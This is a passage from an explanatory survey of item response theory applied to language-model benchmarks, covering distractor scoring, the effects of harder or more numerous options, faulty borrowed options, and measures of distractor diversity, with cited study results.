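The gain is largest for weak examinees, partly because they give more wrong answers to analyze. How often the distractors are chosen does not by itself increase the gain. If the two distractors had the same slope, strong and weak examinees who got the item wrong would split between them in the same proportions, so the second term would be zero however many people chose them.

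Bock found this pattern in his data, a large sample of answers to 20 vocabulary items. Scoring every option gave substantially more precise ability estimates for people below the median and about the same precision for people above it.

Storme and colleagues measured the gain from using wrong choices among 2,949 French job applicants, who each completed 20 logical series with six options per item. Nested models fitted the answers better than Bock's did. Using the wrong choices raised reliability from 0.849 to 0.867 with a two-parameter first stage, and from 0.868 to 0.887 with a three-parameter one. By the Spearman–Brown formula, which relates reliability to test length, adding three or four items would have raised it about as much. Most of the improvement was again at the lower end of the scale. On one item, the curves for two distractors were far enough apart to be useful only around θ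 = −2.7 and below, a range that would include about one applicant in 300 if ability were normally distributed.

### Wrong answers from 189 language models

In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a far larger gain for language models. They believe they are the first to apply the nominal response model to such systems. They tested 189 models, including models with downloadable weights from 64 families, which range from 70 million to 235 billion parameters and were released between February 2019 and May 2026. They also tested frontier-scale systems, including DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Kimi-K2.6, through official online interfaces. The test combined 31,554 items from 14 benchmarks, each with two to ten options (5.82 on average). Each model had to answer immediately, without written reasoning, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each option letter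 as its first token.

They argue that language models break Bock's assumptions in ways that people mostly don't, and they added three terms to the equation to deal with this. For a given language model and item, the exponent for option k becomes

(1 − G) × s × (a_k θ + c_k + δ_k) + G × ρ_k.

The language model's sharpness, s, describes how concentrated its probabilities are. If one model gives three options probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, a model with the same preferences but twice the sharpness would give them 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Both would choose the same option every time, but without s the equation could give the second model a higher ability estimate just because it is more confident.

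The term δ_k is the language model's bias toward the kth position, regardless of which option is there. Fei and colleagues estimate it from the answers, so they don't need to repeat every item with the options reordered.

The last addition describes how a language model answers when an item is too hard for it. The gate G lies between 0 and 1 and rises as the item's difficulty exceeds the model's ability. As G rises, the answer depends less on the content of the options and more on the model's fallback habit ρ_k, such as a tendency to answer A. This addition serves the same purpose as the guessing floor, but lets each language model guess differently. Setting s to 1 and the other additions to zero reduces the equation to Bock's.

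To test the equation, the researchers hid a fifth of the model–item pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The equation correctly predicted whether the model's answer would be right in 84.0% of cases, compared with 82.3% for the best of the ordinary curves. It correctly predicted which option the model would prefer in 70.7% of cases, compared with 64.3% for the best right-or-wrong curve, even when that curve was supplemented with each distractor's overall popularity, and 67.0% for Bock's equation fitted to each model's top choice. Removing any one of the three additions lowered accuracy by less than 0.3 points, but removing all three lowered it by 5 points.

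These results are good evidence that language models' mistakes aren't random, but weaker evidence about a new kind of model, because the hidden pairs came from models whose other answers the researchers had used. They had often also used answers from closely related models with similar errors.

Fei and colleagues then applied the information formula to the fitted curves. On average, recording which distractor a model chose added 101% to the information in a right-or-wrong score. They also counted "informative distractors", wrong options that are the single most likely answer at some level of ability. Both distractors in the Burkina Faso example would qualify. Newer benchmarks tended to have more informative distractors, and many recent ones had more than one per item.

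The researchers also tested how well wrong answers alone could be used to estimate a language model's ability. They fitted the item curves on four-fifths of the models, then estimated the ability of the rest in two ways, once from which items they got right and once from the distractors they chose on the items they got wrong. They compared both with a reference estimate that used all the information. The rank correlation with the reference, which is 1 when two orderings are identical, was 0.979 for the estimate based on which items were right and 0.943 for the one based on distractors.

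A practical use is shorter testing. Fei and colleagues ranked new language models using 41 items chosen for how informative they were, and got much the same order as with the whole bank of 31,554 items. The Kendall correlation between the two rankings was 0.85, which means they agree on the order of more than nine in ten pairs of models.

### How far the evidence goes

The 101% figure describes the fitted curves, so its accuracy depends on theirs. Fei and colleagues point out that the gain was positive on every benchmark, but the formula could not have shown a loss, because a variance can't be negative. Errors in the estimated slopes can also inflate the gain. If two distractors truly have the same slope, the choice between them reveals nothing about ability. But their estimated slopes will almost always differ a little, and the formula counts any difference as information. In the Burkina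 Faso example at θ = −1, a spurious difference of 0.5 between two equally popular distractors would add 0.06 to the 0.20 of information from right-or-wrong scoring.

García-Pérez (2014), in *Multiple-Choice Tests*, found this kind of problem in tests of people. On a real data set, both Bock's equation and Thissen and Steinberg's multiple-choice model appeared to extract more information than the three-parameter curve. After closer inspection and two simulation studies, he concluded that the advantage was an artefact. He judged Bock's equation structurally unsuited to multiple-choice items. The multiple-choice model did outperform the three-parameter curve, but only when distractors became more and then less popular as ability increased (or the reverse), a pattern he says is rare in real data.

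Bock's equation makes every option whose slope lies between the highest and the lowest in its item rise and then fall in popularity along the scale. The informative distractors that Fei and colleagues count, which are most popular in the middle of the scale, therefore may not show that language models are an exception. Distractor plots drawn without an equation would be better evidence. A simulation with known abilities, like García-Pérez's, could show how much of the 101% remains.

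The small number of examinees is another reason for caution. Fei and colleagues estimate about 300,000 option slopes and intercepts from 189 language models. Smith, Kazmi and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing item response theory models for ranking incorrect response options*, followed a guideline of at least ten examinees for every number estimated. They fitted Bock's equation to a 47-item physics test twice, using 12,388 sets of student answers from one source and then 9,875 from another. The equation identified the correct answer to every item in both data sets, but it ranked the wrong options differently for most items. On seven items, the most popular wrong option had the highest slope of any wrong option in one data set and the lowest, or joint lowest, in the other.

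A language model gives a probability for every option, which is more information than a student's single choice. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) uses the probability of the correct option as a fractional response in a two-parameter curve, so 0.7 counts as seven-tenths of a right answer. Its simulations started with 100 examinees with right-or-wrong answers. Adding 50 examinees with probabilities improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong answers. However, the simulations assumed that both kinds of response have the same average for a given ability.

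Real records contradicted that assumption. Takayama and Shimizu compared 22 language models that appeared on two public leaderboards for the MMLU benchmark, one recording probabilities and the other generated answers. The generated answers tended to give higher ability estimates. The main reason seems to be the difference in scoring. A model that gives the correct answer to every item a probability of 0.60 gets every item right by its top choice, but averages only 0.60 by probability. When Takayama and Shimizu converted the probabilities into top choices, most of the gap in average scores disappeared.

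Confidence may also explain why Bock's equation did badly in the only comparison that Fei and colleagues made with an outside standard. They compared several ability estimates with the July 2026 ranking on Arena.ai, where people choose between two models' replies to open-ended prompts. The rank correlations cover 48 language models:

| Measure | Rank correlation with Arena |
|---|---|
| Bock's equation, full probabilities | 0.766 |
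| Bock's equation, top choice only | 0.831 |
| Plain accuracy | 0.866 |
| Four-parameter curve | 0.885 |
| Bock's equation with the added terms | 0.920 |

Taking account of wrong options made the ranking worse than counting right answers did, until the researchers also corrected for sharpness, position and fallback guessing. Using the full probabilities made it even worse, as one would expect if differences in confidence were distorting the ability estimates. The comparison doesn't include a right-or-wrong curve with the same corrections, so we can't tell how much of the final improvement comes from the wrong options. The lead over the four-parameter curve is also modest for a sample of 48. Arena measures which replies people like, and that depends on many things besides knowledge.

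The result for wrong answers alone has no independent standard to check it against. Its reference abilities come from the same equation and partly from the same wrong answers, so some agreement is built in. The wide range of models also raises the agreement, since almost any sensible measure will rank a 70-million-parameter model below a recent frontier one. Scoring answers only as right or wrong came closer to the reference, at 0.979, so the distractors can do little to change the ranking when the test has tens of thousands of items.

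This test may also measure more than the choice of distractor. A mistake on an easy item is evidence of low ability whichever distractor the model picked. To exclude that evidence, the calculation has to use the probability of each distractor given that the answer is wrong, as the second stage of Suh and Bolt's equation does. Fei and colleagues don't make clear whether their calculation did this.

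All of these abilities describe answers given immediately, without written reasoning. On a mathematics item, a language model answering this way may choose a distractor because it looks like a typical answer, then choose the correct answer when allowed a few lines of reasoning. The distractor would reflect the model's first impression and reveal little about what it can work out.

### One ability or several

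Fei and colleagues place medicine, logic, reading and common sense on a single ability scale, which they name as a limitation. If the models that choose a particular wrong diagnosis are strong reasoners with little medical knowledge, the diagnosis will therefore get a fairly high slope and look like a near miss. The slope shows which models choose an option, but not why. In one of the paper's examples, from the science benchmark ARC-Challenge, the correct answer is "the Sun" and the researchers interpret the choice of "Saturn" as partial knowledge. That is plausible, but a false belief common among models of middling ability would produce the same curve.

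Takayama and Shimizu fitted each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately, and the results differed greatly. The average discrimination was 1.93 in high school government and politics but 0.16 in high school mathematics, where 121 of the 270 items had a slope of zero, so a higher estimated ability did not raise the expected probability of the right answer. One likely reason is that the models had no chance to do any working before their answer probabilities were measured. The researchers also found signs that a single dimension accounts for more of the variation in high school psychology than in abstract algebra, so even one subject may need more than one scale.

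In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for differences between models that a single ability score would not show. They analysed right-or-wrong results from 1,348 language models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. Their method gives each model an overall ability and each item an overall difficulty, then places models and items on a map. The closer an item is to a model, the better the model does on it relative to what ability and difficulty alone predict.

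Two of the models, a small Phi-3 and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek, got 3,253 and 3,239 items right, but on 2,158 items only one of them was right. Two models that each had an independent 56% chance of getting each item right would differ on even more items, about 2,830, so the number of differences is less informative than their pattern.

On the Web of Lies task, a model named BgGPT was right on all 122 items whose answer was "Yes" and wrong on all 128 whose answer was "No". Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite. Each scored about 50%, and each result is what a model would get by giving the same answer every time. A single ability score would place the two together in the middle of the scale, although neither had shown that it could solve any of the problems.

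Luo and colleagues estimated how much of each model's score came from such tendencies, which may reflect the content of the answers as well as a preference for certain words or letters. Excluding this part of the score moved the Phi model from 396th place to 814th and the DeepSeek model from 344th to 97th, and the median change was 61 places. The position term used by Fei and colleagues removes only part of this effect because it assumes that a model's bias toward each position is the same on every task.

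Correcting for such habits does not necessarily give a better ranking. In a separate experiment with 17 language models, Luo and colleagues compared lettered scoring with scoring by the full text of the options. The correlation between the two rankings fell from 0.980 to 0.882 when the researchers adjusted the lettered scores for each model's label effects. The adjustment may have removed some real differences in performance along with the habits.

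The nested equation can be used to check whether distractors and right answers measure the same thing. Storme and colleagues describe a proposal to use one ability for the first stage (whether the answer is right) and another for the second (which distractor the examinee chooses). If the two abilities were closely correlated across language models, a model's choice of distractor would be evidence about the ability that its accuracy score measures. If they weren't, the choice could still help predict the model's next mistake, but adding it to the score would mix knowledge with something else.

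## What happens to scores when wrong options are harder or more numerous?

Making the wrong options harder to rule out, or adding more of them, usually lowers a language model's accuracy. The model may be making fewer lucky guesses, in which case its score better reflects what it knows. The new options may also have made the question faulty, for instance if one of them is also correct and the model loses a point for choosing it. A long list can also be hard to work through, even for a model that would recognise the right answer in a short one.

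The guessing equation, accuracy = K + (1 − K)/m, gives the fall in accuracy to expect from fewer lucky guesses alone. A model that knows 80% of the answers (K = 0.8) and otherwise guesses among four options it can't rule out (m = 4) has an expected accuracy of 85%. With ten such options, this drops to 82%. If the model could rule out two of the original four, its accuracy would fall from 90% to 82%, so a much larger fall needs another explanation.

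### Harder options, same number

Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025), in *From Understanding to Generation*, made two multiple-choice versions of TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that normally call for a written answer. One question asks which European country was the first to abolish capital punishment, and the correct answer is Norway. In one version, the wrong options were "Chicago Bears", "Ballet" and "6", taken at random from the answers to other questions. In the other, a Llama model wrote the wrong options "Germany", "Italy" and "Poland". None of the random options is a country, so a model can rule out all three without knowing any history.

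In *Wrong Answers Can Also Be Useful*, Mozafari, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.3-70B write ten wrong answers to each of 10,000 factual questions and rate how plausible each one was. They then gave 1,000 of the questions to eight models, once with the three most plausible wrong answers as options and once with the three least plausible. Accuracy was lower with the most plausible ones. People who compared pairs of the wrong answers agreed with Llama's ratings 79% of the time (87% on easy questions and 69% on hard ones).

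Some of that fall may come from faulty items. The researchers' automatic filter removed duplicates and invalid ratings, but it did not check for correct answers marked as wrong. Those would tend to get high plausibility ratings and so end up in the harder version.

*Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (Lee and Son, 2026) reduced this risk by using a task with answers that software can check. The model sees a list of Korean sentences and must find the one with a spelling or spacing error. Three spell checkers all had to accept a sentence for it to be used as a distractor, and all had to reject it for it to be used as the key. The easy version drew its distractors from short, simple sentences. The full version also used longer ones with more of the constructions that writers often get wrong. With four options and the same 30 errors to find, the harder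 distractors lowered the accuracy of EXAONE-4.0, a Korean model, from 99.8% to 81.2%. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell only from 100.0% to 98.8%.

### Number or plausibility?

Adding options usually adds plausible ones too, so accuracy could fall because of the number of options or their plausibility. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects by combining the options from five four-option questions about the same long passage into one list of 20. The model must then match each question with its answer. Accuracy fell for all eleven models tested, from 95.5% to 92.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 70.4% to 46.7% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

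They then kept the questions, the right answers and the number of options the same, but replaced every wrong option with the right answer to a question about a different passage. Every model scored at least as well as it had with four options. Only five of the 20 options had anything to do with the passage, and the model could easily rule out the others. So for these models, 20 options were harder than four only when the extra ones were plausible.

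Two experiments that removed options fit this result. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark about the morals of fables, compares eight-option items with five-option versions that leave out the distractors the model had never chosen. GPT-4o rose only from 71.7% to 73.1%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 63.1% to 63.9%. In the guessing equation, the number of printed options k fell from eight to five while the number of live options m hardly changed. *SinhalaMMLU* (2025) took five-option questions from Sri Lankan school-leaving examinations and removed one wrong option at random, which will sometimes be a live option, and every model tested improved.

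Extra options also affect a model's score less when the model works out the answer before processing the list. In late 2024, Song, Chakraborty and colleagues gave five models 300 arithmetic word problems with either five or eleven options (*Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, 2025). In the five-option version, one wrong number was 5% away from the right answer, one was 20% away, and one came from combining the numbers in the problem incorrectly. The eleven-option version had three wrong numbers of each kind. Both lists ended with "Something else".

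When "Something else" was never the right choice, GPT-4o scored 91.3% with five options and 91.7% with eleven, while Gemma 7B fell from 67.3% to 45.7%. The researchers read the models' reasoning and found that the share of problems Gemma reasoned through correctly fell by only 5 points. Most of its loss must therefore have come from problems where its reasoning was faulty anyway, or from picking the wrong option after reasoning correctly.

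### MMLU-Pro and the move to ten options

MMLU-Pro, the best-known benchmark with extra options, came out in 2024 because the leading models' scores on MMLU had bunched together near the top. It drops easy questions, adds others that require more reasoning, and raises the number of options from four to ten. A language model wrote the additional options and experts reviewed them, but some faulty ones remained.

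OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, but its original MMLU-Pro score, as quoted in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), was only 72.6%. Fewer lucky guesses can explain only part of this 16-point fall. If the model can't rule out any options on either test when it doesn't know the answer, the guessing equation predicts a fall of about 2 points. Even if it can rule out two of MMLU's four options but none of MMLU-Pro's ten, the equation predicts a fall of 9 points. The rest could come from harder questions, distractors that match the model's misconceptions, or faulty items. We can't tell from the two scores how much each contributed, because the questions changed along with the options.

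MMLU-Pro's extra difficulty lasted about two years. In September 2026, Eltahir and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 89.8% on MMLU-Pro items when answering directly. Its score fell by only about 1 point when it had to choose from 30 options, pooled from three questions.

### A hundred options and more

Lee and Son kept their 30 spelling errors fixed and raised the number of options from four to 100. They ran each error 1,000 times at each length, drawing new distractors and shuffling the order every time. Accuracy in the two versions was:

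| Model | Easy, 4 options | Easy, 100 options | Full, 4 options | Full, 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100.0% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.5% | 98.1% | 97.3% | 71.7% |
| A.X-4.0 | 97.7% | 95.1% | 89.0% | 56.6% |
| HyperCLOVAX-Think | 98.9% | 80.0% | 92.6% | 21.2% |
| EXAONE-4.0 | 99.8% | 71.4% | 81.2% | 14.0% |

(The paper's appendix gives 82.7% instead of 85.7% for Gemini 3 Pro.)

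Most models lost far more in the full version, so the number of wrong options and their plausibility reinforce each other. Having fewer lucky guesses explains very little of the drop. By the guessing equation, EXAONE's score of 81.2% with four options should have fallen to 75% with 100, but it fell to 14%.

Accuracy falls partly because the longer list tests more knowledge. To find the faulty sentence among 100, a model has to recognise that the other 99 are correct. Suppose it recognises each correct sentence with a probability of 0.996, independently of the others. It will then recognise all three correct sentences in a four-option item 98.8% of the time, which matches Gemini 3 Pro's score, but all 99 in the long version only 67% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro did better than 67%, but the calculation shows that accuracy can fall a long way without any guessing, because the model has more chances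 to make a mistake. A low score with 100 options therefore doesn't mean that a model's high score with four was luck.

Some models also stopped comparing the options properly. In the full 100-option version, HyperCLOVAX-Think picked one of the first ten sentences 53 percentage points more often than the error was there, and EXAONE did so 31 points more often. For the two Gemini models and A.X-4.0, the excess was below 3 points.

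To test whether longer prompts caused the lower scores, Lee and Son padded the prompts with irrelevant text, so that even those with short lists ran to between about 2,000 and 5,000 tokens. With 100 options, changing the padding text or its position moved the scores of the Gemini models and A.X-4.0 by less than 14 points, but HyperCLOVAX-Think lost up to 48 points in the easy version when the padding was in English. Length alone is therefore not the main cause for most of the models, but it could be for some. The study covers only one task and 30 errors. Across those errors, the 95% interval for Gemini 3 Pro's score on the full version, after correction for guessing, runs from 77% to 94%.

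Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, found similar falls on other tasks. On a diagnosis task built from hospital records, GPT-5.4 scored 98.5% with five options, 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640. A long list of diagnoses may contain more than one that fits the patient, which would add to the fall. Adding up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text to the prompts of three smaller models, without changing the options, changed accuracy by at most 8.5 points. An option's position in the list mattered more than the added text. With 160 options, Llama-3.1-8B chose from the first fifth of the list 81% of the time on the diagnosis task.

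Lin and colleagues also tested two ways to make a long list easier to handle. In one, the model picks a winner from each of several small groups, then chooses among the winners in further rounds. The other combines the model's answers over several shuffled orders of the list. With 160 options, each method raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by about 20 points, both on the diagnosis task and on a task of picking out the relevant passage. The model and the options were the same, so at least this much of the fall in accuracy came from trouble with the list rather than missing knowledge.

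### Turkish MMLU Pro

Bayram (2026), in *Turkish MMLU Pro*, tested whether adding options spoils the questions. He took 12,000 Turkish examination questions with five options each and added five more, all copied word for word from other questions on the same subject. For each question, a program searched for similar questions and collected up to 100 of their options, from which Gemma 4 26B chose five. Its instructions were to avoid options that would also be correct, but to choose five even if none was suitable.

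OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 981 of the questions in both forms:

| Stems | Questions | Five options | Ten options | Change (points) | Right answers lost | Lost to borrowed options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 981 | 93.7% | 83.1% | −10.6 | 115 | 102 |
| Flagged as negative | 250 | 88.4% | 64.0% | −24.4 | 66 | 64 |
| Others | 731 | 95.5% | 89.6% | −5.9 | 49 | 38 |

Astra also gained 11 answers, so its net loss was 104. Bayram calculates that a model that either knows an answer or guesses at random would have lost only 0.8 points. Even if Astra had been guessing between two plausible options before and among ten afterwards, its score would have fallen by about 5 points.

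The large difference between negative stems and the rest suggests a fault in the items. A distractor is wrong only for a particular stem. Suppose an item asks which of five cities is not in Burkina Faso. The key is Bamako, and the distractors are Ouagadougou, Bobo-Dioulasso, Koudougou and Banfora. If the program borrows Niamey from a question about Niger, the item has two right answers, and a model that picks Niamey loses the point. Almost any borrowed city would cause the same problem, because nearly all the world's cities are outside Burkina Faso. A stem that asks for the country's capital rarely has this problem, because almost any borrowed city is a wrong answer to it.

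Bayram identified negative stems with a keyword rule that looks for Turkish words and endings with meanings such as "not" and "except". Questions with these stems made up a quarter of the shared set but 61 of the 104 net losses. Negative wording by itself doesn't seem to lower Astra's accuracy much. On the full set of 6,200 five-option questions that the shared ones came from, Astra scored 92.5% on negative stems and 93.7% on the others.

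Of the 115 lost answers, 102 went to borrowed options, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Astra had already chosen the correct answer over the four original distractors on all 115 questions. If it then changed its answer, it was likely to choose a new option, whether that option was correct or merely tempting.

Bayram therefore had two native speakers of Turkish check a sample of 200 questions for more than one defensible answer. The first reviewer recorded 47 such questions, and the second recorded 31 and left 25 unresolved. The first judged both the marked key and a borrowed option defensible on 43 questions, and the second did so on 15. These counts are rough because the reviewers weren't specialists in each subject, Bayram used the first reviewer's answers to correct the second's, and he could not establish whether they had used AI tools. Even so, the problem is probably not confined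 to a handful of questions.

The 5.9-point fall on the other stems is harder to interpret, though it is still about ten times what random guessing predicts. Some of the borrowed options may be good distractors that exposed gaps in Astra's knowledge, while others may be correct answers to stems that the keyword rule missed. Bayram also shuffled the options after adding the new ones, which changed the order of the original five on 973 of the 981 questions. He has planned but not yet run a version that keeps the original options in place as A to E and adds the borrowed ones as F to J.

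For these reasons, Bayram does not claim that the lower score measures knowledge better, and he advises against using the ten-option scores to rank models.

### Telling a harder item from a broken one

The most direct check is whether the marked answer is still the only correct one after new options are added. Bayram suggests rejecting an item when nobody can find five options that are certainly wrong. Eltahir and colleagues screen their pooled lists with three language models. Each model is given the passage, the question, the marked answer and the whole list, and names any other option that also answers the question. If two of the three name one, the researchers flag the question and can compare results with and without it. The screen takes little effort, but all three models may make the same factual error or miss the same ambiguity.

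Testers can also check whether the changed items still separate strong models from weak ones. Suppose a strong model always answers a ten-option item correctly and a weak one picks at random, so their expected scores are 100% and 10%. If a second correct option replaces a distractor but the answer key accepts only the original, a strong model that picks each correct option equally often has an expected score of 50%. The weak model's stays at 10%, so the gap shrinks from 90 points to 40.

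Bayram's results show some sign of this. The four smaller models that he ran on all 12,000 questions scored between 40.3% and 71.7% on ordinary stems, a spread of 31 points, and between 19.4% and 40.6% on negative stems, a spread of 21. The two groups cover different mixtures of subjects, so ambiguity may not be the only cause.

In Eltahir and colleagues' experiment, the gap between the best and worst models grew from 25 points to 46 when they pooled the options. A wider gap is encouraging, but it can have causes other than knowledge. In Lee and Son's full version, the gap grew from 18 points to 72, partly because the weakest models resorted to picking from the first few options. Eltahir and colleagues have better grounds for attributing their gap to knowledge because scores did not fall when they used equally long lists of unrelated options.

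A third check compares the scores with answers that the model gives without seeing any options. If a harder version works by removing lucky guesses, its score should move towards the unaided one. Song and colleagues' arithmetic problems allow this comparison:

| Model | No options | Five options | Eleven options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 91.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.6% | 83.7% | 71.7% |
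| Llama 3 8B | 75.3% | 77.3% | 74.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 58.7% | 67.3% | 45.7% |

The three weaker models scored above their unaided level with five options, as expected if they sometimes guessed correctly, but below it with eleven. For GPT-3.5 and Gemma, the underestimate with eleven options was larger than the overestimate with five. Each problem has a single numerical solution, so the items are unlikely to have had two right answers. The wrong numbers close to the right one seem to have led the models to miss answers they could otherwise have produced.

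Correlation with unaided scores is a less demanding test. Hangya and colleagues compared written-answer and multiple-choice scores for eight models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, at successive stages of training. On TriviaQA, the average correlation was 0.87 with plausible distractors and 0.86 with random ones. Across their tasks, random distractors gave a higher correlation for the smaller models, and plausible ones gave a slightly higher correlation for the larger models. The researchers suggest that weak models make errors so far from the right answer that even an unrelated option can mislead them, while stronger models make closer errors that only a plausible distractor can reveal. But a high correlation shows only that two scores rise and fall together, so options like "Chicago Bears" can inflate every score by a similar amount and leave the correlation almost unchanged.

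## Does it matter how varied the wrong options are?

The variety, or diversity, of an item's distractors is how much they differ from each other in meaning and in the error they represent. If three plausible distractors all represent the same error, the item tests only one thing, because an examinee who knows enough to avoid that error can rule out all three.

Take a question about the year in which Burkina Faso became independent. The key is 1960. The country was then Upper Volta, and it took its present name in 1984. Here are two possible sets of distractors:

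| Option | One confusion | Three confusions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1960 (key) | 1960 (key) |
| B | 1983 | 1919 |
| C | 1984 | 1958 |
| D | 1985 | 1984 |

In the first version, all three wrong dates come from mistaking the change of name for independence. Someone who knows only that the country was already independent in the 1970s can rule out all three, so they will answer correctly without knowing the year. In the second version, each wrong date comes from a different confusion. France created the colony of Upper Volta in 1919 and gave it self-government in 1958, two years before full independence. The same person can rule out only 1984 and has a one in three chance of guessing correctly.

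Variety can lower scores even when each distractor is individually just as easy to rule out. Suppose that nobody in a group recognises the correct answer, but half the group can rule out any given distractor. In the first version, the same half can rule out all three distractors and so find the answer, while the rest guess among four options. Accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5/4, or 62.5%. In the second version, suppose that whether someone can rule out one distractor is independent of whether they can rule out another. The formula from the Nedelsky model then gives an accuracy of only 47%.

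However, variety doesn't make a single right answer more conclusive. In the second version, only an eighth of the group can rule out all three dates, so 73% of the right answers involve some guessing, compared with 20% in the first. A tester learns more from the wrong answers in the second version. Choosing 1919 suggests a different gap in knowledge from choosing 1984, whereas the choice between 1983 and 1985 suggests almost nothing.

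### Different errors in the same form

Near-identical distractors can also help an examinee who knows no history. In the first version, 1960 is the only date outside the 1980s, which may be enough to make a guesser pick it. If two options are paraphrases of each other, the examinee can reject both, because only one option can be correct. *KNIGHT* (Amanlou, Shafiee Moghaddam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes multiple-choice questions. The paper treats near-duplicate options as a flaw that inflates chance performance, and subject experts counted the items that contained them.

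The opposite danger is that the options differ so much in form that a model can pick out the key without knowing the answer. Suppose the distractors for the independence question were "During the First World War", "After a war with Mali" and "It never did". They represent three different errors, but the question asks for a year and the key is the only option that is a year.

Item writers therefore need distractors that reflect different errors but are worded alike. *Experiences and Lessons Learned Creating and Validating Concept Inventories for Cybersecurity* (2020) follows guidelines under which each distractor should represent some misconception, no two options should overlap, and none should stand out in structure, format, grammar or length. This is fairly easy in vocabulary tests, where every option is a single word. In a study of 924 German fourth-graders, Ludewig and colleagues distinguished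 confusion between words that look alike, such as "talk" and "task", from confusion between words that are related in meaning but aren't synonyms. Distractors of both kinds made items harder and better at separating strong pupils from weak ones.

### Scoring variety from the text

In *Assessing Distractors in Multiple-Choice Tests*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023) score three properties of distractors separately. The questions test reading comprehension, and most of the scores come from a model trained to answer such questions.

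For incorrectness, the model judges each option separately and gives the probability that the option is correct. A distractor passes if this probability is below a threshold, which is 0.25 for one collection of tests and 0.04 for another. For plausibility, the model divides its probability among all the options, and the score is 1 minus the highest probability. When the model's answer is right, this score is the total probability it gave to the distractors.

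For diversity, a second model takes two distractors and the question, and gives a score e between 0 and 1 for how far the two are equivalent as answers. Then

diversity = 1 − average of e over all pairs of distractors.

If the three pairs in an item score 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, the average is 0.4 and the diversity is 0.6.

On RACE++, a large set of English reading questions, average diversity rose from 0.67 at middle-school level to 0.76 in high school and 0.81 in college. Plausibility also rose, from 0.118 to 0.157 and 0.180, but these figures nearly match the model's error rates at the three levels (11.9%, 15.6% and 18.4%), so the plausibility score mainly measures how hard the questions were for that one model. The diversity score's weakness is that it compares answers, not the errors behind them. The dates 1983, 1984 and 1985 are not equivalent answers, so they could score as diverse even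 though a single fact rules out all three.

### The effective number of distractors

Another way to measure variety uses what examinees chose. Let p_i be the share of wrong answers that went to distractor i or, for a language model, its share of the probability that the model spread over the distractors. The effective number of distractors is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

N = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i).

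N is about 3 when the three wrong options have shares of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, but only about 1.1 when the shares are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, because nearly everyone who answered wrongly chose the same option.

Diener, Frick and Kriek (2026), in *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors*, propose this number as a quick check for teachers who want to know whether a class shares a misconception. They compare it with an older measure of concentration, which uses the sum of the squared shares. One divided by that sum is also an effective number, but it gives more weight to the most popular distractor. The two can disagree, as they do for the second and third of these classes:

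| Wrong answers for each of four distractors | From entropy | From squares |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 11, 1, 1, 1 | 2.13 | 1.58 |
| 7, 5, 0, 0 | 1.97 | 1.95 |
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The second class is slightly more varied than the third when measured by entropy, because its wrong answers include all four distractors, but less varied when measured by the squares, because most of its students chose the same one.

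Both versions count the options in use, even when several of them reflect the same error. If examinees split evenly among 1983, 1984 and 1985, N is 3, the same as it would be for three separate confusions. Diener and colleagues found an example in a mechanics test they gave to physics students in Botswana. On two neighbouring items about an object that reverses direction, 80% and 83% of one class's wrong answers matched the same documented misconception, but the effective number, as a share of the distractors available, was 0.68 on one item and 0.28 on the other. They attribute the gap mainly to how many of the options expressed that misconception. The pattern did not hold in two other groups of items, where a poor match between the students' errors and the documented ones seemed to matter more.

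### Entropy over the options a model did not pick

Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, adapt the idea to benchmarks for language models. They remove the option that the model picked, rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one, and compute

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i / log₂(n − 1),

where n is the number of options, including the one removed. Dividing by log₂(n − 1) puts the result between 0, when one remaining option has all the probability, and 1, when the remaining options share it equally. If a model gives four options 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, the last three become 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and H is 0.94.

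Song and Park sampled 1,000 items from each of four benchmarks and averaged H over three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In HellaSwag, the model must choose the most likely continuation of a short description. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge.

| Benchmark | Average H | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.572 | 91.4% |
| HellaSwag | 0.552 | 73.3% |
| MMLU | 0.536 | 60.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.488 | 83.4% |

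With three options remaining, the effective number of options is 3 to the power H, so these averages correspond to between 1.7 and 1.9 options. The averages reflect some correct answers as well as distractors, because when a model answers wrongly, the correct answer is among the three options it did not pick. Models answered wrongly on about 40% of the MMLU items.

The differences between benchmarks are also much smaller than the differences between models. On the same CommonsenseQA items, the average was 0.754 for Gemma-2 9B, 0.390 for Llama-3 8B and 0.320 for Qwen-2.5 7B. The models hardly agreed on individual items. The average rank correlation between pairs of these three models ranged from 0.03 on MMLU to 0.18 on CommonsenseQA, and adding three larger models brought it close to zero on every benchmark.

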